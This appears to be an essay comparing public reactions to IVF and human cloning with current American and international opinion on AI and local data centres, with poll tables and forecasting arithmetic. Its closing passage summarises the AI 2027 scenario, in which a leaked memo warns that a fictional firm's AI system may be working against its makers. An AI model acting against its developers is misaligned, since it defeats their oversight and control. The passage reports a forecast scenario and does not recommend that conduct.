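In IVF, a doctor removes eggs from a woman's ovaries, and laboratory staff mix them with sperm in a dish. If a sperm fertilises an egg, the embryo grows for a few days before the doctor places it in the womb. This bypasses the fallopian tubes, where fertilisation normally happens, so it can help a woman whose tubes are blocked. The British researchers Robert Edwards, Patrick Steptoe and Jean Purdy reported in 1970 that they had fertilised human eggs this way. The Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the US health department (then called HEW), reported in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) that 32 attempts to transfer an embryo had led to four pregnancies and two healthy births by January 1979.

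In January 1971 James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, told a congressional panel that IVF research could lead to attempts to clone people. Leon Kass, a biologist and philosopher, published a fuller case against IVF that November. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972) reprints it.

Kass's main argument was that the first children born through IVF would be experimental subjects who had not consented. Researchers had seen no gross deformities in mice and rabbits, but they had not looked systematically for subtler or later defects, and nobody had yet managed IVF in monkeys. Even healthy births in monkeys would not rule out mental disability in humans. A parent may accept a risky treatment for a sick child, but IVF does not treat the child, who would not exist without it. Kass added that IVF does not cure the mother either,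 since her fallopian tubes stay blocked, and that doctors would instead be treating her desire for a baby.

One difficulty with this argument is that a child may not be wronged by a risk that came with the only life open to that child. Kass thought the child could be wronged, and for the same reason he said that couples should adopt if both partners carry a severe genetic disease. His moratorium, taken strictly, could also never have ended, because he wanted doctors to stop trying to produce IVF babies until researchers had assured the procedure's safety, but held that only trials in humans could fully test it.

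In 1972 the Journal of the American Medical Association also called for a moratorium. Not every doctor agreed. *From Natural Fertilization to Bokanovskikication* (1972), a letter to the journal that had published Kass, accused him of invoking Nazism and denied that researchers were ignoring the risks.

Most critics argued that people should reject IVF but did not forecast that they would. Kass came closest to a forecast when he asked readers to consider "the likely public reaction" if the first baby were badly deformed. He expected "sweeping, immoderate and throttling controls" if scientists did not regulate themselves. The Congressional Research Service noted in 1972 that the loudest criticism of genetic engineering, in which it included IVF, came from biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, but not yet from the general public.

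### The halt to federal funding

The US government stopped funding research on IVF, though it never banned the procedure. In August 1975 the health department ruled that it would fund no project involving human IVF until an ethics board had reviewed it. The department then appointed no board for two years, which amounted to a moratorium on funding.

Officials had given IVF little attention when they wrote the rules, partly because they thought successful embryo transfer in humans was unlikely soon. The Ford Foundation, a private funder, made a similar judgement. It stopped supporting Edwards in the early 1970s because its scientific advisers thought other research was more promising, as the sociologist Bernard Barber recalled in the Ethics Advisory Board's *Appendix* (1979). Both forecasts were too pessimistic about what the technology could do.

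Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England on 25 July 1978, and the US health secretary asked the new board to review IVF as a whole. The board heard 179 witnesses at eleven public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters and postcards. The most common objection to funding was that human life deserves respect from fertilisation. In 1979 the board found IVF research ethically acceptable under certain conditions, but no secretary acted on its advice, and its charter expired in 1980. Congress dropped the review requirement in 1993, and since 1996 it has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos.

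The opponents therefore secured lasting limits on public funding but did not stop IVF. American clinics used private money, and the first American IVF baby was born in 1981.

### What people told pollsters

There is little evidence of what the public thought of IVF before the first birth. Popular histories report that a 1969 Harris poll found most Americans thought IVF babies, then still hypothetical, were "against God's will". *Responses to the Opinion Poll Questionnaire on Medical Ethics* (Albert, 1975) summarises a small poll by a journal for scientists who are Christians, whose readers were not typical of the country. Respondents gave "test tube babies" an average of 1.15 on a scale from 1 ("rarely" ethical) to 4 (always ethical).

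Gallup and Harris both polled Americans about IVF in early August 1978. Gallup's interviewers explained the procedure and said that some people opposed it as "not natural", while others favoured it because it let a husband and wife have a child when they otherwise could not. Sixty per cent favoured it, 27 per cent opposed it and 53 per cent said they would use it themselves. Catholics also favoured it, by 56 per cent to 32 per cent, although their church called it illicit.

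Support was 75 per cent among people who could explain the procedure and 53 per cent among those who couldn't. Gallup therefore thought that understanding was the key to these attitudes, but education may explain much of the gap. Support was 74 per cent among people who had been to college and 30 per cent among those who had only been to grade school, and the college group was also far more likely to explain IVF correctly.

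Harris interviewed 1,501 women and asked about particular uses and conditions:

| Harris poll of American women, August 1978 | Yes (%) | No (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of the procedure | 52 | 24 |
| Would consider using it themselves | 48 | 44 |
| Allow doctors to discard spare fertilised eggs | 45 | 40 |
| Favour federal money for research | 42 | 50 |
| Available now, rather than after more tests for birth defects | 24 | 63 |

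Nearly two-thirds of these women wanted a pause until researchers had tested the procedure's safety, as Kass had proposed seven years earlier, though their purpose differed from his. Eighty-five per cent thought IVF should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, but only 22 per cent would have offered it to single women with the same problem, and 11 per cent to lesbians or homosexuals.

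Approval of IVF later grew. The most consistent series is from Australia, where the share who approved of IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 per cent in 1981 to 86 per cent in 2001, according to Kovacs, Morgan and Wood's *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. In the United States, a 2013 Pew survey found that 12 per cent considered using IVF morally wrong and 46 per cent did not see it as a moral issue, according to The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?*. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in May 2024, 82 per cent called it morally acceptable and 10 per cent called it wrong.

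The American questions differ too much to give an exact trend, but part of the rise could have come from younger generations replacing older ones. In 1978, 71 per cent of Americans under 30 favoured IVF, compared with 47 per cent of those aged 50 or over. By 2024 almost every adult belonged to that younger group or to a later generation. If nobody had changed their mind and later generations had approved at the same rate as that group, approval would still have risen from 60 to about 71 per cent, half of the 22-point difference between the two Gallup polls. This estimate is probably too high, since some people may have favoured IVF in 1978 because they were young and hoping for children.

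Use of IVF also grew. The Browns' second daughter, born four years after Louise, was reportedly only the fortieth IVF child in the world (*The beginning of becoming a human*). Countries that reported figures recorded 11,323 such births in 1989 and 404,364 in 2010, though some of the increase may come from more countries reporting (*Beliefs, attitudes and funding of assisted reproductive technology*). In 2023, the international committee that monitors the field announced that the total had reached at least 12 million (*Investigating the Association of Assisted Reproduction Techniques and Adverse Perinatal Outcomes*). If births continued at 400,000 a year, the total would have passed 13 million by now.

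### The disputes that remain

Americans seem about as evenly divided over the status of the embryo as they were in 1978, despite 46 years of familiarity with IVF. Gallup found in 2024 that 49 per cent thought destroying frozen IVF embryos was morally acceptable and 43 per cent thought it was wrong. The 1978 Harris poll found a 45 to 40 split on discarding fertilised eggs, though it surveyed only women and worded the question differently.

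In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under state law, and several clinics suspended treatment. Within three weeks the legislature passed a law protecting patients and providers from liability. That June, AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) found that about six in ten adults, including 56 per cent of Republicans, favoured protecting access. The Catholic Church still objects that IVF separates procreation from sex between spouses, and in 2024 Southern Baptists debated a resolution critical of IVF. But 63 per cent of weekly churchgoers approved of IVF that year, according to Illinois Baptist.

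Some countries have been slower than others to relax the restriction of IVF to married couples. France opened it to single women and lesbian couples only in 2021, and Italy has limited it to heterosexual couples since 2004.

### The clones that never came

To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell of the animal they want to copy. They stimulate the egg to divide, then transfer the embryo to a womb. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996 and announced the result in February 1997. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts.

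Several people soon promised human clones. Richard Seed, a physicist who had testified at the Ethics Advisory Board's hearings on IVF, announced his plan in 1998. In 2001 the fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos said they expected to clone a baby within a few years. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, claimed in December 2002 that the first cloned baby had been born. It never produced evidence, and nobody has since shown that a cloned child exists.

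Opinion was hostile from the start. According to CNN/USA Today/Gallup's *Americans* (1997), 88 per cent thought human cloning would be morally wrong in the month that the world learned of Dolly. Gallup's *Cloning* shows the answers to a question about its morality since 2001:

| Year | Cloning humans is morally acceptable (%) | Morally wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7 | 88 |
| 2010 | 9 | 88 |
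| 2018 | 16 | 81 |
| 2026 | 9 | 86 |

The small rise to 2018 has since reversed. But we cannot conclude that public opinion alone stopped human cloning, because the technology fails the capability check. Scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys from body cells only in late 2017, when they obtained two healthy macaques from 79 transferred embryos. Many countries, including Britain, also made reproductive cloning a crime.

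### Why opinion of IVF and cloning differed

The most common explanation for the public's acceptance of IVF is that it produced a healthy child. *From Embryos to Adults*, a medical review, concludes that the first healthy IVF children quickly turned fear into enthusiasm. Everyone involved understood how much depended on Louise Brown's health. According to *A Baby Named Louise*, Steptoe and Edwards transferred the embryo only after her parents had agreed to a test during pregnancy, and to an abortion if it showed an abnormality. Doctors ran more than 60 tests on her in her first days, and the newspaper group that bought her story would pay the full price only if she was not seriously disabled. A television documentary then showed her healthy at six weeks old.

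No poll asked the same question just before and just after her birth, so we can't measure how much her health changed opinion. Animal cloning gives some reason to doubt that it changed opinion much. Cloned cattle, horses and dogs have lived in good health for years, but the share of Americans who find animal cloning acceptable fell from 31 per cent in 2001 to 27 per cent in 2026, a record low. The comparison is imperfect, because few people have knowingly seen a cloned animal.

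The purpose of IVF explains more of the initial difference. In 1978 people approved of IVF as a way for a husband and wife to have their own baby, so support fell sharply when Harris asked about single women. A similar purpose made cloning less unpopular, but most people still disapproved. In Yankelovich Partners' *America* (1998), 63 per cent disapproved of cloning to give infertile couples more embryos, 78 per cent of cloning babies as a source of organs, and 86 per cent of cloning to give parents a twin at a later date. Many people seem to object to copying a human being whatever the reason.

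Kass's worry about unknown risks applied to both technologies. The early IVF children were mostly healthy, although transferring several embryos led to many twins and premature births, whereas cloned animals often died before or soon after birth. But safety can't be the only objection to cloning, because opposition was already at 88 per cent in February 1997, when the public had barely heard of the technique.

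IVF also had far more potential users than cloning. In the Harris poll, 28 per cent of women said they had tried for a year without getting pregnant or a doctor had warned them to expect trouble. Almost nobody needs cloning to become a parent, since IVF and donated sperm or eggs already help most infertile couples. IVF's potential users were not yet organised in August 1978, so they can't explain the approval then, but the quick change of law in Alabama shows how much influence patients and clinics have gained since.

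IVF and cloning differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from these two cases alone how much each difference mattered. IVF's familiar purpose seems to explain the first polls best, while the birth of healthy children and the growing number of parents who had used IVF probably helped approval last.

### The missing cells

Nuclear power, supersonic airliners and modified crops come up whenever people discuss public rejection because their forecasts went wrong. Such a list is selected by outcome, meaning that a technology gets on to it only if the public seems to have stopped it. IVF would never appear on it, though its critics were as eminent as any. A fair list would have four cells:

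| | Rejection lasted | Rejection faded or never came |
|---|---|---|
| **People expected rejection** | Human cloning | IVF |
| **People did not expect it** | Modified food in European supermarkets | Contact lenses, pocket calculators and most other products |

Where each technology belongs in the table is a matter of judgement. Genetically modified food could arguably move to the top row because of Europe's earlier dispute over hormones in beef. Nuclear power could change columns, since support for it has returned in many countries.

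The right-hand column matters because a forecaster needs a base rate, which is how often something happens among all the cases where it could have happened. The invented numbers below describe two worlds in which the public permanently rejected the same 15 technologies:

| | Rejection lasted | Faded or never came | Chance of lasting rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, rejection expected | 6 | 4 | 60% |
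| World A, not expected | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| World B, rejection expected | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| World B, not expected | 9 | 441 | 2% |

Someone who studied only the 15 rejected technologies could not tell World A from World B, because nine of the 15 rejections came as a surprise in both. But a technology that nobody has warned about has a 30 per cent chance of lasting rejection in World A and a 2 per cent chance in World B. Warnings are informative in both worlds, even though four out of five are wrong in World B.

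The right-hand column is also harder to fill, because people forget fears that came to nothing and seldom write histories of products that nobody opposed. One solution is to start from a list written before the outcomes were known, such as Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations of 1967, and record which ones people had expected the public to resist and which ones it did resist.

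## Public opinion on AI and opposition to data centres

It is too early to say whether the public will reject artificial intelligence (AI), come to accept it as it did IVF, or go on using it while disliking it. More than a billion people use AI, many of them through chatbots, but more Americans think it is bad for society than good. Since 2025 many have also turned against data centres, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Towns can refuse to host these buildings, which gives them a say they don't have over chatbots.

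### What people think of AI

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good. Asked about its effect on them personally, 50 per cent said good and 49 per cent bad. Seventeen per cent called AI extremely bad for society, and only 2 per cent called it extremely good. Most saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers (73 per cent) and that it would eliminate many jobs (65 per cent). A third saw a high risk of human extinction, about the same share as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

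The Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The table uses figures from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026):

| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults (%) | More concerned, under 30 (%) | More excited than concerned, all adults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
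| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 9 |

Concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT, the first chatbot to reach a mass audience, came out in November 2022. Among adults as a whole, concern has barely changed since, even though AI has become far more capable. Adults under 30 are the exception, and in 2026, for the first time, a majority of them were more concerned than excited. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026.

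Swiss opinion worsened over the same period. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to the same questionnaire from 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in decision-making rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and the share who wanted humans to decide alone rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations described. Each wave sampled different people, so the survey can't show who changed their mind. It also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events in those 17 months. Swiss news coverage of AI tripled during the boom, so many people may have been forming a first opinion.

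Opinion also depends on what AI is for. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people tend to support AI that helps a professional, as in medical diagnosis, and are warier of AI that replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. In the summer of 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans about 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one in which more people expected AI to help than to harm.

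### The swing against data centres

Gallup first asked about data centres in telephone interviews with about 1,000 adults between 2 and 18 March 2026. It asked whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Seventy-one per cent were opposed, 48 per cent strongly, and 27 per cent were in favour (Gallup, 2026). Fewer respondents opposed a local nuclear plant.

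Gallup has no earlier figures for comparison, but the climate news site Heatmap has repeatedly commissioned Embold Research to ask voters about a data centre near their home. The results below come from Pluribus News (2026), Futurism, NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) and Alexander's *American opposition to AI grows* (2026).

| Heatmap poll | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
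|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 43 | 42 |
| February 2026 | not available | 51 |
| May 2026 | 21 | 71 |
| August 2026 | about 15 | 75 |

Opposition to data centres rose by 33 points in a year, including 20 points between February and May. Opponents went from trailing supporters by 1 point to leading them by about 60. That swing was more than twice as large as the one against nuclear reactors after the Three Mile Island accident, and it happened without an accident. The swing against reactors partly reversed within months, so this one may not last.

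A second pollster recorded a similar change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in February and March, and 61 per cent in June and July. Views of AI in general did not change significantly. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade was 42 per cent in the first survey and 39 per cent in the second.

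The exact level of opposition is less certain than the direction. Between 8 and 13 August, Heatmap's pollster questioned 2,045 registered voters and found 75 per cent opposed. Between 8 and 12 August, the British polling firm Public First questioned 2,007 adults and found only 46 per cent opposed and 26 per cent in favour. The remaining 28 per cent took neither side in the Public First poll, whereas only about 10 per cent did in Heatmap's. If those 28 per cent had divided in the same proportions as everyone else, opposition would have been:

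46 + 28 × 46/72 ≈ 64 per cent

Undecided respondents therefore account for about 18 points of the 29-point gap between the two polls. Differences in wording and sampling probably account for the rest. Roughly a quarter of Americans seem to have no firm view of data centres but will give one if a pollster presses them.

### Why data centres became the target

Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre, a modest size for the biggest operators, uses as much electricity as 90,000 homes. Data centres' share of American electricity use has grown from 1.9 per cent in 2018 to about 4.4 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Neighbours fear that this demand will raise their bills. If a utility has to build power stations and lines for a new data centre, regulators may let it spread the cost over all its customers. If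 the utility has spare capacity, a big new customer can instead help to cover existing costs and hold bills down. In a survey by Harvard's Salata Institute, 66 per cent of respondents thought a data centre would raise electricity prices and 8 per cent thought it would lower them.

Many data centres also evaporate water to cool their computers. Clark and Halsey cite a Microsoft site in Iowa that used 11.5 million gallons in one month while training an AI model, about as much as seven golf courses. All American data centres together consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons in 2023, according to Fortune. Dividing this by 12 and applying the same yardstick gives:

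17 billion ÷ 12 ÷ 11.5 million × 7 ≈ 860 golf courses

The United States has about 16,000 golf courses, so this water use is small nationally, although the figure excludes the water that power stations use to supply the electricity. One large site can still be a serious burden on a dry town.

People also complain about the land that data centres cover and the noise of their fans and backup generators. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists both among voters' worries, and jobs, investment and property tax among the benefits that supporters name. The construction jobs end when the building opens, and a finished data centre needs few staff for its size. Residents also have to weigh these jobs against the ones they expect AI to eliminate elsewhere.

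People who oppose data centres mostly give practical reasons. In a Fox News poll of July 2026, which Alexander describes, energy and water were the leading reasons and dislike of AI came far behind. But people don't always know or say why they hold a view, and surveys that avoid asking for reasons give AI a larger part. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) describes the August poll by Public First, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants more data centres, helped to run. It asked about the same kind of building with different purposes and locations:

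| Public First poll, August 2026 | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warehouse in your community | 44 | 23 | +21 |
| More data centres in America for online banking, video and photos | 42 | 24 | +18 |
| More data centres in America to train AI models | 31 | 33 | −2 |
| A data centre in your community | 26 | 46 | −20 |

Changing a data centre's purpose from banking to AI lowers net support by 20 points, although the two buildings could be identical. Asking about the respondent's own community lowers it by about another 18. That question named no purpose, but by August many people probably assumed it was AI. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from an experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. People judged the other facilities on their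 own pros and cons, but judged the whole AI industry when they considered a data centre.

The Annenberg survey is consistent with a moderate link between negative views of AI and opposition to local data centres, although heavy AI users opposed the centres almost as often as non-users did (60 per cent against 64 per cent). Only 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, against 54 per cent of non-users. If people who expected harm were 25 points more likely to oppose a local data centre, this 25-point difference would make non-users only about 6 points more opposed than heavy users (0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06), close to the 4 points the survey found.

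Dislike of AI can therefore help explain why a data centre is less popular than a warehouse, but not why opposition rose in 2026, because views of AI hardly changed that spring. By contrast, more Americans came to see data centres as a drain on resources between January and July, according to Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026). Party politics also contributed. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reports that opposition grew in both parties over those six months, but much faster among Democrats. By July, 53 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 33 per cent of Donald Trump's voters opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026).

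Financial benefits have not settled opposition to data centres, which suggests that higher bills are not the only objection. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that President Trump's proposed "data center dividend" appears to have backfired. People may have doubted that the money would come, or taken the offer as an admission of harm. Tax revenue has not won lasting support in Virginia either, the state with the most data centres. Development Docket (2026), which summarises a Washington Post and Schar School poll, reports that statewide support fell from 69 to 35 per cent in three years, even though the revenue had let Loudoun County cut property taxes by 30 per cent.

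### Countries that want them

Public First also surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*). Only 26 per cent of Americans supported building more data centres, the lowest share of any country surveyed. TechInformed reports that support was about a third in Britain, France and Germany, 65 per cent in India and 74 per cent in Nigeria.

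Public opinion in China is also favourable. GZERO Media reports that 77 per cent of people there think AI's potential benefits outweigh its environmental costs, the highest share of any country, and attributes this partly to pride in the national electronics industry. China has 449 data centres against 5,427 in the United States, so far fewer people live near one, and the one-party state makes it hard to organise against them. Chinese citizens who dislike a data centre may also be less willing to tell a pollster.

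Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a survey in which 31 per cent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. In Singapore, the share was 81 per cent. European shoppers similarly distrusted their officials after BSE.

### Blocked, delayed or moved

Three organisations count the projects affected by opposition, each in a different way. Heatmap counts cancellations that followed local opposition, which Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) lists by year. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks political risk for developers, counts delays as well as cancellations. Its figures appear in Development Docket for 2025, Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*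 (2026). The research firm Relae counts projects stopped by community pushback, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Counted by | Period | Projects | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2023 | 2 | | Cancelled |
| Heatmap | 2024 | 6 | | Cancelled |
| Heatmap | 2025 | 25 | | Cancelled |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | at least 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
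| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Relae | July–September 2025 | 7 | | Cancelled |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled |

Most of the value in the larger totals probably came from projects that were delayed rather than blocked. In its first report, in 2025, Data Center Watch found that opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects over two years and delayed another $46 billion, according to Exponent (2025). Blocked projects therefore made up 28 per cent of the combined value. If the same share applied to the $198 billion total for the first half of 2026, about $56 billion of projects would have been blocked. Relae's figure of $64 billion of cancellations in a single quarter suggests that outright refusals have since become more common,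 although the two organisations may define a stopped project differently.

These numbers also overstate the effect of opposition. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, which does research for AI firms, and doesn't attribute every stoppage wholly to protest. Developers announce more projects than they expect to build, and may blame neighbours when a project is failing. Delays also have other causes. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, and that the research firm Sightline had found only nine cancellations.

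Nobody seems to have measured how many refused projects moved elsewhere. Of Relae's 16 cancellations, developers withdrew five and could try another town. Local governments stopped the other 11 by denying permission or banning data centres through zoning. Texas had many projects in 2025 but no cancellations linked to local opposition, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*, so developers who lost in Indiana or Virginia could turn there. Large companies can also avoid needing a new site by expanding those they already own, as Clark and Halsey point out.

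Developers are finding it harder to move projects elsewhere. By August 2026 more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centres, according to NationofChange. That is a small share of the country's more than 38,000 county, city and township governments, though most of those places would never attract a data centre. New York has adopted the first statewide moratorium on new projects, covering the largest data centres. Texas had paused permits for large data centres by the summer, according to the Annenberg survey, and Cleveland has paused some kinds. Data Center Watch (2026) observes in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that governments now often act before any developer has proposed a project.

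Whether refusals reduce the total depends on how many other places remain. Developers build the smaller of two numbers:

sites built = the smaller of (sites wanted) and (suitable sites × accepted share)

Suppose that developers want 40 sites and have found 100 suitable ones. Local acceptance could fall from 90% to 40% and they could still build all 40. If only 50 of the sites could get a connection to the power grid, developers would fall short once acceptance dropped below 80%. Clark and Halsey argue that grid connections, rather than local approval, are the main bottleneck for the largest operators. They were probably right in February 2026, but a shortage of connections also makes each refused site harder to replace.

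### The November 2026 midterms

In the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. All but one went against the industry, according to Trapnell. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Urbana and several other communities there approved complete bans, while others banned sites that use more than 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin community will require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Some measures, including several in Illinois, were only advisory.

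Towns hold such votes where opponents are already organised, so 40 out of 41 doesn't mean that 98 per cent of American towns would vote the same way. But in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of people across Ohio supported a temporary ban on new data centre construction, which suggests that the towns that voted were not unusual.

The effect on candidates is harder to isolate. Democrats who campaigned against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet. The state's new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that may cost about $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock's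 *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Politicians in both parties had noticed the polls by then, and Alexander describes Republican advertisements that attacked Democrats for supporting data centres.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to opposition to data centres. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports a finding by Humans First, a campaign group, that Republican counties with projects moved away from the party. This is good evidence only if similar counties without projects moved less. The Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found mixed effects in rural counties. Candidates also tied data centres to electricity prices and tax breaks, which would have been issues in 2026 anyway.

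The election's winners will influence data centre construction more than the local measures will. Governors appoint regulators and sign tax laws, and within three weeks of the election senior House Democrats called for a national moratorium. That would stop companies from moving projects to another state, although they could still build abroad.

### Wide use and rising investment

About half of American adults use AI chatbots. Of those who don't, 60 per cent say they are not interested, and few cite a lack of access or skill, according to another Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026). The share of workers who use AI in their jobs rose from 16 per cent in 2024 to 21 per cent. In the Annenberg survey, 34 per cent of adults had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

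The gap between use and approval resembles the one for social media, but people who disapprove of data centres have an extra reason to keep using AI. Someone in Ohio can vote against a data centre to avoid its noise and still use a chatbot that runs in Iowa. Europeans do something similar when they avoid genetically modified food but eat meat from animals raised on genetically modified soya. Opposing a local data centre while using AI daily is consistent, unless enough towns refuse data centres to make the service slower or more expensive.

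The research firm Dell'Oro estimated that worldwide capital spending on data centres rose by 57 per cent in 2025 to more than $700 billion and was on track to pass $1 trillion in 2026 (CIO Dive, 2026). Amazon planned to double its capital spending to about $200 billion. *US Data Center Construction Fell Amid Permit and Power Delays* (Gittelsohn, February 2026) reported that, over roughly the same period, construction of new data centres in the United States fell for the first time since 2020. Spending can rise while US construction falls because much of the money buys chips and servers, which companies can install in existing buildings or in other countries. But construction may have to recover before spending can keep growing at this rate.

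### The four checks so far

AI models do much of what their makers promised, and in mathematics and programming they have exceeded most forecasts. Data centres also do what developers say they will, though promises about local jobs and bills are disputed.

American data centre construction had already fallen by February 2026, when Heatmap's poll found only 51 per cent opposed. Most of the swing in national opinion came later, too late to have started the decline, as with reactor orders in the 1970s. Organised local opposition may still have contributed, since Heatmap counted 25 cancellations in 2025 and permits were one cause of delay. Use of AI and investment in it have not fallen.

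The United States has about twelve times as many data centres as China but much less public support for them, which counts against the view that public opinion controls deployment. Building may cause opposition, as GZERO Media suggests, because people object once a data centre is planned near them. If so, support in India and Nigeria could fall as their industries grow. Comparisons between American states are more useful than those between countries. Texas had low support but no cancellations in 2025, so state policy and room to build mattered more than opinion there. Its pause on permits and its new governor will provide a better test of whether opinion affects deployment.

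Problems such as scarce grid connections, late equipment and the cost of finance could hold back construction even without public opposition. Opposition can also make it harder to get a grid connection, since a developer may lose its place in the queue for power during a two-year dispute over a permit.

Values seem to have changed least. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries on religion, politics, science and other subjects. General optimism about science and technology best predicted whether someone thought AI was good for humanity. They then sorted people into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their views of AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49 to 62 per cent across the groups, so most of the disagreement was between people with similar values.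 Secular reasoning was associated with approval of AI in one group and, less certainly, with disapproval in another.

Values seldom change fast enough to explain a 33-point rise in opposition within a year, even if opposition is strongly linked to values. The timing suggests that attitudes changed twice, towards AI in general by 2023 and towards data centres in 2026. Beliefs about local costs explain much of the second change, and people gave those costs a higher priority because they were already worried about their electricity bills. The complaints are based on standards much older than AI, such as fair bills, clean water and a say over what gets built next door.

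Young people's opinions may matter most in the long run. In 1978 Americans under 30 were the keenest on IVF, but today's under-30s are the group most opposed to local data centres, at 70 per cent in the Annenberg survey. In the October poll, 65 per cent of under-30s called AI bad for society. They may change their minds as they grow older, but if they don't, opposition would grow as they replace older generations.

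## What current AI forecasts assume about public values

Cohort replacement takes decades, so a forecaster who expects AI to transform the world by 2028 can safely ignore it. That forecaster has less reason to ignore faster changes, such as the 33-point rise in opposition to local data centres in one year.

A forecaster can leave public acceptance out, hold it constant, let it change without affecting the result, or let it change the result. Each approach appears in prominent AI forecasts. One widely read scenario has two endings, and public acceptance changes in both but affects the result in only one.

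### A scenario in which the public objects

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might come to outperform the best humans at every intellectual task by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to do AI research. Each system helps build a better one, so progress accelerates. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to outperform humans in this way, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

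In the scenario AI 2027, the public dislikes AI from early on. In late 2026, ten thousand people protest against it in Washington. By July 2027, 25 per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain, the fictional leading AI company, and 60 per cent disapprove. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its makers, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

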